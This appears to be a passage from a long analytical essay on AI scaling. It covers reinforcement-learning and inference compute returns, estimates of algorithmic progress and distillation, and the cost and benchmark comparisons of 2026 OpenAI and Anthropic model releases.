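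Low information per token does not by itself explain a shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute per bit, its curve on a logarithmic axis would shift to the right but rise just as steeply. The slope would be shallower only if the information per unit of compute kept falling during training. This happens if attempts get longer as the model improves, but it is unclear whether the effect is large enough to explain Ord's estimate.

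Counting bits also ignores how useful they are. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps. It also reports that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. It proposes that most of what a model learns from predicting tokens has little to do with succeeding at the task, while the single bit from RL is entirely about success.

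On this account, RL works well only when the base model can already almost do the task, because if no attempt succeeds, the model has almost nothing to learn from. Developers therefore often train the model first on material that resembles the task, to raise its success rate enough for RL to begin. The gain from RL thus depends on how good the base model is, which is another reason not to treat pre-training and RL as independent contributions.

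Ord accepts that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn and that some bits are more useful than others. He suspects that the shortage of information mainly affects breadth, so RL could make a model very good at the tasks a developer chooses but produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with more pre-training.

### Better RL methods and performance ceilings

In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI agreed that increasing inference is often more efficient than increasing RL for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. But RL also lets a model do some tasks it previously could not do with any amount of thinking, and a ratio between two slopes does not capture this.

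Epoch AI mainly objects that the 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points from charts with unlabelled axes. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the training cost. Since then, developers have probably found better methods and built better training tasks. They have also applied much of their RL to new subjects rather than mathematics and programming, where the early curves came from.

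With Ord's readings, the RL slope is 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much compute. Doubling the slope to 33 points would reduce that to 66 times, less than the 100 times he found for inference. According to Epoch AI, a recent study showed a difference in slope of this size between an older RL method, GRPO, and a newer one. The study used far less compute than OpenAI, so it doesn't show what the slopes are for the leading models.

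Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on that study. They trained most of their models on mathematics problems and limited the reasoning to about 12,000 tokens in most runs. They found that the success rate on problems held back from training follows this curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

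R0 is the initial success rate, C is the RL compute, and A is the success rate that the model approaches with unlimited training. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the rise is.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to its first half, with A = 0.645 and B = 1.70, closely predicted the second half. With these values, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only about five times as much compute. At ten times Cmid, the model has made 98% of its possible gain, so further RL adds almost nothing.

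This differs from the long, shallow line that Ord drew through OpenAI's results. The two are hard to compare, because one covers a small model on a single set of problems and the other covers two leading models on an exam. Both could be right if developers keep raising the ceiling, because a series of short, steep curves, each ending higher than the last, could look to an outsider like one long, gradual rise. The slope of that rise would then depend on how quickly developers find ways to raise the ceiling as well as on how much RL compute they use.

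Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the ceiling, A. With one method, calculating the network's final layer more precisely raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model, a version of Meta's Llama 4 with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute. The return to RL therefore depends on both model size and reasoning length, so estimates based on varying RL compute alone miss part of what more RL can do.

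Many other changes to the method mainly affected the speed of learning. When Khatri's team took its final recipe and replaced the formula that turns results into network updates with an older version, B fell from 2.01 to 1.77 while the ceiling stayed about the same. Doubling the slope would therefore probably require several improvements at once.

The study also shows how easily extrapolation can go wrong. The team fitted a power law, the usual formula for pre-training, to the first half of the longest run. The fit predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but performance levelled off near 65%.

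Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did find that a power law fitted their data well. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. For each model, the logarithm of the error rate fell in a straight line as the logarithm of RL compute rose. Under a power law, the error rate keeps falling towards zero as compute grows, so the law may describe only the part of training before the curve flattens.

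Larger models learned more from the same RL compute, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one for the same compute because it could complete more training steps. Tan and colleagues also found that using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using it 100 times led to overfitting. A shortage of new problems therefore need not stop RL scaling immediately.

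A steady trend may also depend on how researchers measure performance. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents at Google DeepMind. Average game scores did not extrapolate well to larger training runs. But when they compared agents level by level and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess, the ratings rose by about 220 to 240 points for every tenfold increase in compute. This trend held for runs up to 100 times larger than those used to fit it. The agents were small networks rather than language models, but the result is a reason for caution about slopes measured on a single exam. The team also doubts that every RL task has a scaling law.

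Some evidence supports Ord's suspicion that RL produces narrow gains. The models in Tan's study improved on mathematics tests they had not trained on, from school problems to AIME, but hardly at all on programming and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Commercial reasoning models seem to improve more broadly. Of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on only about 10%, and gains of more than 5 points on most of the rest. However, developers train these models on many kinds of tasks, and benchmarks tend to consist of problems with easily checked answers, which are also the best suited to RL.

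## Experiments and estimates on training scale and algorithmic progress

In experiments by Khatri's and Tan's teams, larger models learned more from the same RL compute. After training, a larger model could also help by solving harder problems or by solving the same problems in fewer tokens. Only using fewer tokens would reduce the computation needed for problems that smaller models can already solve. A model with twice as many active parameters takes about twice the computation per token, so it would have to use about half as many tokens to match the smaller model's total computation.

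### Do larger models reason more briefly?

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made all five by distilling its large reasoning model R1 into existing networks. The models had to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list. The team made each task harder by lengthening the input from 2 items to 500, and generated 100 random problems at each length.

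They described the chance of solving a problem with n items as

p(n) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) × exp(−n/ν)

Here p0 is roughly the success rate on the shortest problems, and p∞ is the rate on extremely long ones, which can be well above zero when a model can guess between two answers. Capability is measured by ν, the number of items added to the list by the time the model's lead over p∞ shrinks to 37% of what it was. The team assumed that ν rises as a power of the parameter count, and used a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate the curves for all five models and the common trend together. This method lets each network deviate from the trend and gives a range of plausible values for the trend.

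Larger networks solved longer problems. On addition, ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest, a 14-fold increase for 47 times as many parameters. Doubling the parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, and returns diminished on the other three tasks too.

But larger networks did not systematically write shorter answers. On the task of finding an item in a list, the average length of a correct answer was proportional to the parameter count to the power of −0.03, so it barely changed with size. Larger models' answers may have been slightly longer on the brackets task and slightly shorter on the zeros-and-ones task. If the answers are equally long, the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 47 times as much computation per answer as the smallest one, so it is worth using only for problems that the smaller models get wrong.

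The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five models. The 95% interval for that power runs from −0.32 to 0.25, so under the underlying trend, the largest model's answers could be anywhere from less than a third to more than two and a half times as long as the smallest model's. The tasks may also limit how short an answer can be, because adding up 200 numbers takes a certain number of steps for any model. All five models learned from the same teacher, so they may have copied its way of answering as well as its skills. Laber and colleagues also note that current training methods may reward correct answers without rewarding short ones.

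These results are consistent with the FrontierMath example, in which GPT-5.2 needed far fewer tokens than o4-mini, because those two models differ in training and perhaps also in size. The experiment suggests that developers can't count on a larger network alone to shorten the reasoning, at least for arithmetic and simple algorithms on open models.

### Had the returns to pre-training fallen?

GPT-4.5 was the most prominent test of whether much more pre-training was still worthwhile. It disappointed many users and scored below o3-mini, a model about 50 times cheaper. A month and a half after the release, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5. One explanation is that additional pre-training no longer improved models as much as before. Another is that it worked as well as ever, but developers had found cheaper ways to get the same improvement.

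The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tries to separate the effects of training scale and algorithmic progress with a natural experiment. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because so little time passed, the essay assumes that Meta's methods hardly changed and that differences in benchmark scores mostly reflect pre-training compute. It fits a trend to these models and uses it to predict GPT-4.5's score. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

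This supports the view that the returns had held up, but the test depends on how much compute OpenAI used. The essay assumes ten times as much as for GPT-4, or about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI used 6 × 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov conjectures, that would be 24 times as much as for GPT-4, and the trend would predict a higher score.

As a check, the essay also starts from GPT-4's score and adds the improvement expected from ten times more compute and two years of better methods, assuming efficiency grows fourfold per year. That makes 10 × 16, or 160 times as much effective compute, so more than half of the expected improvement, on a logarithmic scale, comes from assumed progress in methods. One reader of the essay also objected that developers' post-training had become more effective and perhaps more focused on these benchmarks. Without access to the base models, outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-4.5's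 score came from pre-training.

Even if the returns held, the larger model may not have been worth its cost. Developers had already matched GPT-4 with much smaller networks. According to the essay, they did so by finishing pre-training on better data, then training the models on synthetic examples and on human and AI feedback. RL on chains of thought later brought much larger gains in mathematics and programming. While these options were cheap, a company could rationally delay scaling up pre-training another tenfold.

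The essay predicts that pre-training will return once they run out. Customers use models for many purposes, so a developer would have to do RL in many subjects, and RL in one subject can make a model worse at others. Tan's team saw this when their larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The essay also argues that a bigger, smarter network will eventually be cheaper because it needs fewer tokens per answer. Laber's team found no good evidence for that effect, although their models were much smaller than those the essay discusses.

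Performance without written reasoning is a more direct sign of what the network itself can do, because longer answers can't contribute. Epoch AI has observed that models are getting better at solving problems this way, which suggests that base models have kept improving. The observation doesn't show whether larger networks, better data or later training caused the improvement.

### How quickly does training get more efficient?

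Progress in training methods is usually measured by how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, 2024) estimates that for language models this compute fell about threefold per year from 2012 to 2023, counting only pre-training. It also estimates that better methods contributed less to progress over that period than more compute did.

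A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Individual benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models max them out, so the team combined 38 of them, with 1,324 scores from 179 models, using the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-curve from 0 to 100%, so a model scores 50% when C equals D. Two models with no benchmark in common can still get comparable values of C if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

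The next step is to separate compute from methods:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k within three Llama families, because Meta trained the models in each family with the same recipe, and found an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 per year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (exp(0.297/0.168)).

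The estimate is very sensitive to k, because if extra compute raises capability only a little, better methods must account for more of the progress. The original Llama and Llama 2 families imply fivefold and fourfold yearly gains, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, but kept it in. The estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

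By a rough calculation from the same numbers, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability per year, of which 0.3 came from methods and data. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to using about 4.4 times more training compute each year. On the central estimate, training compute and better methods contributed almost equally, but because k is uncertain, the share from methods could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths. The formula has no term for inference compute, so b includes any improvement from longer answers, and part of this "algorithmic" progress may be inference scaling.

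On this scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-4 scores 1.60, a gain of 0.49. At the average value of k, scale alone should add 0.39 units if GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, or 0.53 if it used 24 times as much. The actual gain falls between these predictions, so neither suggests that the returns to compute had collapsed. But nearly two years of better methods, at 0.3 units per year, should have added more than half a unit on top, and GPT-4.5 shows little sign of that. This is probably partly because GPT-4.5 did not have reasoning training.

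### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model.

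| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Methods of the most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Methods of the most compute-efficient models | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| MIRI | Least compute to match an existing capability, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

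Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. As with prices, the first model to reach a new level often uses far more compute than necessary, and a method that always picks the successor with the lowest compute includes the full difference in its estimate. Ho and colleagues saw a smaller effect of this kind when their estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold after they switched from the most capable models to those with the best methods.

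The larger reason is that a developer who is catching up can learn from models that already exist. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. This 33-fold reduction is within MIRI's range, but nobody had found a way to train the teacher itself with 33 times less compute.

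Suppose a record-setting model takes 10^26 FLOP to train and a rival matches it a year later with 3 × 10^24. If training on the first model's outputs (distillation) accounts for a tenfold saving, only a factor of about 3.3 is left for a developer trying to build a better model, who has no stronger model to copy. The rate of catch-up progress helps predict how soon smaller companies will be able to reach a dangerous or useful ability. Predicting the next flagship model requires an estimate of how much better methods add to the largest training runs. The MIRI figure would greatly overstate that contribution if distillation explains most of the figure.

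Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate, which makes it better suited to frontier models. The published estimates of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year. Ho's own guess, for all training compute including post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He cautions that his guess might change from day to day.

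He also accepts the serious criticism that his 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Some companies have better methods and data than others, and these may be the companies with the most compute. Parker Whitfill has argued that, after accounting for this, progress could be up to nine times slower than the study estimated.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but their agreement may be a coincidence. The first concerns pre-training compute, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third is the threefold figure from *The Price of Progress*, which Gundlach's team derived from the price of using finished models. There is no obvious reason why training and inference should improve at the same rate.

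### When better methods need more compute

All these estimates assume that efficiency improves with time and multiplies whatever compute a developer has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a separate study from *The Price of Progress*. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

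They first trained small transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, and removed recent improvements one at a time. Most improvements reduced the compute needed for a fixed loss by a factor of less than two. The improvements also overlapped, so that together with the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that carries a running memory through the text, they gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes, the total gain for small models stayed below 100-fold.

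The missing gains appeared when the team trained networks of different sizes. The loss of the transformers fell faster with added compute than that of the LSTMs. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−s) for the old design and as C^(−t) for the new one, with t larger than s. The factor by which the new design saves compute then grows as

C^(1 − s/t)

The saving therefore grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a high loss, 29 times as much to reach a lower one, and, by extrapolation, about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017 training runs.

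Extended to 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the calculation gives three factors:

- The move from LSTMs to early transformers saves a factor of 352.
- The move to Chinchilla's balance between network size and training text saves 3.7.
- Everything else in the account saves about 2.6.

Multiplied together, the factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two depend on scale and multiply to 1,309, which is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. An earlier version of the paper, which Tadepalli used, gave 2,700 for the scale-dependent part and 6,930 for the total. The current total is about half the earlier one, but both versions leave a factor of about 2.6 that does not depend on scale, equivalent to only about 9% per year over 11 years.

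On this account, growth in compute can look like algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer on more compute each year. Measured against an LSTM, the model's efficiency improves by 63% per year, although nobody has invented anything. It stays constant, at twice the baseline, when the comparison is with an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who added the 63% rate to the gains that today's models get from more compute would count the same gains twice.

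If training compute grew more slowly, efficiency would also improve more slowly. The team assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold per year, so a 63% yearly efficiency gain implies that the saving rises roughly as compute to the power of 0.35. The measured gain would fall to about 27% if compute only doubled each year, and to zero if it stopped growing. The benefits also go mostly to the largest developers. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny training run, better methods may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware under Moore's law.

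### How far this reasoning carries

The most obvious weakness is how far the results are extrapolated. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and the main result applies to runs more than 100,000 times larger. Small errors in the slopes grow enormously over that distance, and the estimated total halved between versions. The share of the gain attributed to the two scale-dependent changes is more robust. They still explained most of the gain on a log scale when the team varied the difference in slopes by 25% in either direction. Poor tuning could also have worsened the LSTM results, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs.

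A bigger problem with applying the result to current models is that Gundlach and colleagues' analysis stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning and reinforcement learning. Developers had already adopted transformers and the Chinchilla law by then, so neither change can explain why the compute needed to match older models fell so quickly from 2023 to 2025. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that newer methods may also depend on scale, but they did not test this.

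Better data is the main rival explanation. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that developers gained more from filtered, targeted and synthetic text than from new network designs. An experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports this view. It combined model designs and training methods from 2019 to 2025 with datasets from the same period, which ranged from a collection of about 9 billion tokens to far larger and more carefully filtered ones. The data seemed to matter much more than the designs, although the article calls it naive to conclude that the work on models was unimportant.

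Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data. They estimate from other studies that most historical web datasets differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three, though one newer dataset has a claimed tenfold gain. Those comparisons cover ordinary web text and exclude synthetic data and distillation, which could explain far more of the recent progress.

Epoch AI thinks that data and scale-dependence both matter, but that data probably explains more of the most recent gains. Models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if efficiency gains come mainly from scaling up. If Epoch AI is right, a slowdown in scaling would slow progress less than Gundlach's results imply.

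Data and scale are not fully separate either, because better data may change how steeply performance rises with compute. Millidge describes the success of RL as partly a data breakthrough, because RL first needed good enough base models. Limits on compute could also make new methods harder to find. Gundlach's team points out that an improvement with large benefits at scale may look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so a laboratory that can't run large tests might discard it.

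## What the cheap releases of 2026 show

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and released GPT-6.1 Sol, from its cheaper line, 26 days later. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scores one point below Astra on the Intelligence Index and costs $0.72 per task instead of $3.26. The price of nearly the same score therefore fell 4.5-fold in less than a month, close to the fivefold fall at the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range for a whole year. But Astra was a new flagship, so the price of matching it had a lot of room to fall.

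### Where GPT-6.1 Sol's savings came from

GPT-6.1 Sol was OpenAI's third Sol model of 2026, and the prices of all three are public. The table gives each model's cost per task at maximum effort, with Astra for comparison. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra come from TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report on version 4.3 of the index. The other two scores are calculated from the score gaps that Artificial Analysis reports.

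| Model | Score | Input / output price per million tokens | Cached input price | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | $4 / $20 | $0.40 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 | $2 / $10 | $0.20 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $2 / $10 | $0.10 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $10 / $50 | $1.00 | $3.26 |

OpenAI had already cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol once. Willison quotes a launch price of $5 for input and $30 for output. By September, the reseller APIYI (2026) put Astra's price at 2.5 times Sol's "current promotional price", which implies that Sol then cost $4 for input and $20 for output.

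The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol is almost entirely a price cut. Halving every token price would alone have reduced the cost per task from $1.99 to about $1.00. The actual cost was $1.05, so GPT-6 Sol used about 5% more tokens, weighted by price. It scored one point higher.

GPT-6.1 Sol's lower cost is harder to explain. A task costs 31% less than with GPT-6 Sol, even though input and output prices are the same and the new model writes 10% to 30% more output tokens. The only price that changed was for cached input, which OpenAI now discounts by 95% instead of 90%. That halves the price of a cache read, so it could account for the full $0.33 saving per task only if cache reads made up at least $0.66 of GPT-6 Sol's $1.05. The extra output tokens raise that minimum.

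Suppose GPT-6 Sol wrote about 27,000 output tokens per task, as Astra does. Its output would have cost $0.27 and its input $0.78. GPT-6.1 Sol's longer output would cost $0.30 to $0.35, leaving $0.37 to $0.42 for input, a fall of 46% to 53%. Cheaper cache reads could lower the input bill by 50% at most, and only if GPT-6 Sol's entire input bill had been for cache reads. That is impossible because each token is billed once before it can be read from the cache. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore probably read fewer tokens, perhaps by finishing tasks in fewer steps, or got more of them from the cache, where a token costs one-twentieth of the full price.

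The cost per task fell by a factor of 2.8 over both steps. Halved list prices account for about two thirds of that drop on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper caching and changes in token use account for the rest.

Longer output accounts for only part of the four points that GPT-6.1 Sol gained over its predecessor. At low and medium effort, Artificial Analysis found no other model that matched Sol's score with as few output tokens. On the firm's separate index for coding agents, Sol scored 3 points higher at its second-highest effort setting than at its highest, so more computation per task had stopped helping, at least on those tests. At the second-highest setting, Sol scored a point above Astra for less than 15% of the cost.

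Sol's saving over Astra, by contrast, comes entirely from cheaper tokens. Sol's input and output prices are a fifth of Astra's, so if it used as many tokens it would cost $0.65, a fifth of Astra's $3.26. It costs $0.72, so it must use at least 10% more tokens, weighted by price. A smaller active network would explain the lower prices well, because OpenAI sold both models in the same month and presumably had the same chips and serving methods available for each. But OpenAI may also earn a much higher margin on Astra, its flagship.

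Artificial Analysis' article on the release gives no parameter count and does not mention distillation. OpenAI did have a possible teacher model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company had declined to release Astra only a day earlier because of safety concerns. If Sol was distilled from Astra, which is conjecture, its price leaves out the cost of training a larger model that customers can't buy. Wheatley also reports that Sol costs 10 cents per million tokens, but that is the price of cached input, and new input costs 20 times as much.

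GPT-6.1 Sol gained 8 points in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, which may reflect a change in the network or its training text. Based on Li's work on recall, the network may be larger, but better training text or attempting more questions could also have raised the score.

The one-point gap between Sol and Astra also depends on which tests the index includes, and it is small compared with how far other gaps moved when the tests changed. At Astra's launch, Willison quoted Artificial Analysis as placing it beside GPT-5.6 Sol. About a week later, on version 4.3, Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by six points. Over the same period, Claude Fable 5.1's lead over Astra fell from five points to two and then to none. Artificial Analysis had removed GPQA Diamond because the best models were scoring close to the maximum, added tests of software work and business automation, and raised the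 share of hidden test questions from 20% to 45%.

### Equal token prices, unequal bills

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got cheaper in a similar way. Anthropic says it costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. List prices fell by 20%, so the rest of the saving must come from using about a quarter fewer tokens, weighted by price (0.6/0.8 = 0.75).

Opus 5.5 also scores higher on the index, with 58 points at its maximum setting compared with 51 for Opus 5 on version 4.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by late October Opus 5.5 shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index with GPT-6 Astra. Inference scaling does not easily explain a model that improves while using fewer tokens. However, the 40% is Anthropic's own figure, and it may apply to a different effort setting from the one that scored 58.

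Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, has the same token price as GPT-6.1 Sol and scores 56, four points higher, but it used more output tokens per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had measured. At $10 per million, 72,000 output tokens cost as much as an entire task on GPT-6.1 Sol, including the input. List prices don't reflect this difference in token use, and the extra points may have come largely from longer reasoning.

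In September, Anthropic's flagship Claude Fable 5.1 also used far more tokens than OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra. Their input and output prices were the same, and Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists cached input at $0.25 for Fable and $1 for Astra. Yet Fable cost $7.63 per task for the same score, 2.3 times as much as Astra. The difference in tokens must have been even larger, and TRT Haber attributes the gap mainly to Astra's shorter output.

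OpenAI claimed a far larger advantage when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in several steps, at about 5% of the estimated cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI had cut Astra's prices by 20%, to $8 for input and $40 for output. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives the same prices for Fable 5.2, so almost all of the twentyfold difference in cost must come from how many tokens each model used and how many of them were cached.

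The comparison favours OpenAI because Fable ran at maximum effort and Astra one setting lower. The thezvi post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* assumes there was no good reason to set Fable so high. It notes that Fable 5.2 leads the newer version of the Intelligence Index at maximum effort, but one setting lower it ties with the leading OpenAI models at 62. The leaderboard also excluded nine of the 122 tasks from Fable's score because a fallback model had worked on them.

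OpenAI's comparison with its own earlier model is more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same test for less than a third of the cost. Given the 20% price cut, this implies that it used less than 42% as many tokens, weighted by price. On OpenAI's internal GDPval v2 test, the new model wrote only 22% fewer output tokens. The token savings may be real on both tests, but they can't be summarized as a single percentage.

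Costs can also fall without any change to the model. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using robotic arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at an average AI cost of $164.34. After Robocurve added tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, at $12.72 each.

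That is a 13-fold saving, as large as Epoch AI's recent estimate of how much AI prices fall in a year. A change in cost per task between two releases can therefore come partly from improvements in the surrounding software, unless the tester keeps that software the same. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* attributes the contradictory cost comparisons published by two other outlets to differences in this software, effort settings and cache use.

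### What open-weight models add

Open-weight models have published sizes, so anyone can check whether ability has risen without larger networks. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an update with the same network and reported that its accuracy on the 2025 AIME had risen from 70% to 87.5%. The average answer also grew from about 12,000 tokens to 23,000.

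The computation per token was the same, but each answer was nearly twice as long and so took nearly twice as much computation. If a tenfold increase in tokens adds 30 points, as Ord's reading of the o1 chart suggests, the extra length would add about 8 points. The other 9 or so would have come from better training. The estimate is rough because it applies the slope from one model to a different model and a different year's exam.

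Li also found that GPQA Diamond scores rose steadily among open models of constant size. So models have clearly become more capable without getting larger, but longer reasoning accounts for some of the increase.

Distillation makes the rest hard to interpret, since a published parameter count does not show whether a developer trained the model on a closed model's answers. OpenAI regards unauthorized distillation as a risk. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-6.2, which mentions stronger protections against it.

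Open models also trail the best closed ones by a fairly short time. On Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, the strongest open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*. That delay could reflect either a developer waiting for a closed model and then learning from it, or one reaching the same methods independently with less computation.

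Open-weight models are more useful as a check on profit margins, because they already sell close to cost. If closed models were cheap only because of thinner margins, they should rarely undercut open models of the same ability, but in November they did. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) plotted scores against costs on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult professional tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. OpenAI's models were the cheapest at almost every level of performance. The only other model among the cheapest was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at the very bottom of the range.

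OpenAI may be selling below cost. If it isn't, its models must cost less to run than the best open models with the same score, because they activate fewer parameters, are served more efficiently or use fewer tokens.

### Near-parity on harder tests

Two models can have almost the same score on an easy test even if one is clearly more capable, because scores flatten out as they approach 100%. If the stronger model's odds of a correct answer are 1.65 times the weaker model's, it scores 97% on a test where the weaker model scores 95%, and 62% on a test where the weaker model scores 50%. On a very hard test, the scores might be 10% and 15%, which looks like a small gap, but the stronger model completes 50% more tasks.

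The gap between Sol and Astra widened on an unfamiliar kind of task. In November, Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 33.1. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra (71.0) and GPT-6.2 Sol (53.7), were also far apart.

But low price alone doesn't explain these results. Claude Fable 5.1, which had tied with Astra on the Intelligence Index and cost over ten times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, came last with 29.1. GPT-6.2 Sol scored below the current flagship but above September's Astra, at a fifth of that model's token price.

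Strong models with similar overall scores have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164.

OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming test called FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. A buyer might therefore see little difference between the two models in ordinary programming work. But according to the safety assessment in OpenAI's system card, only Astra reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

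Among Anthropic's models, the advantage of Fable 5.2 over Opus 5.5 also depends on task difficulty. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a post on the blog thezvi, finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic advises customers to use Opus 5.5 at medium effort by default. Opus 5.5 had the highest score on GDPx when the benchmark launched, at 12%. Fable 5.2 later scored 16.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra 19.3%. Both newer models might have scored higher if safety filters had not blocked some of the biology, cybersecurity and alignment tasks.

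### From benchmarks to finished work

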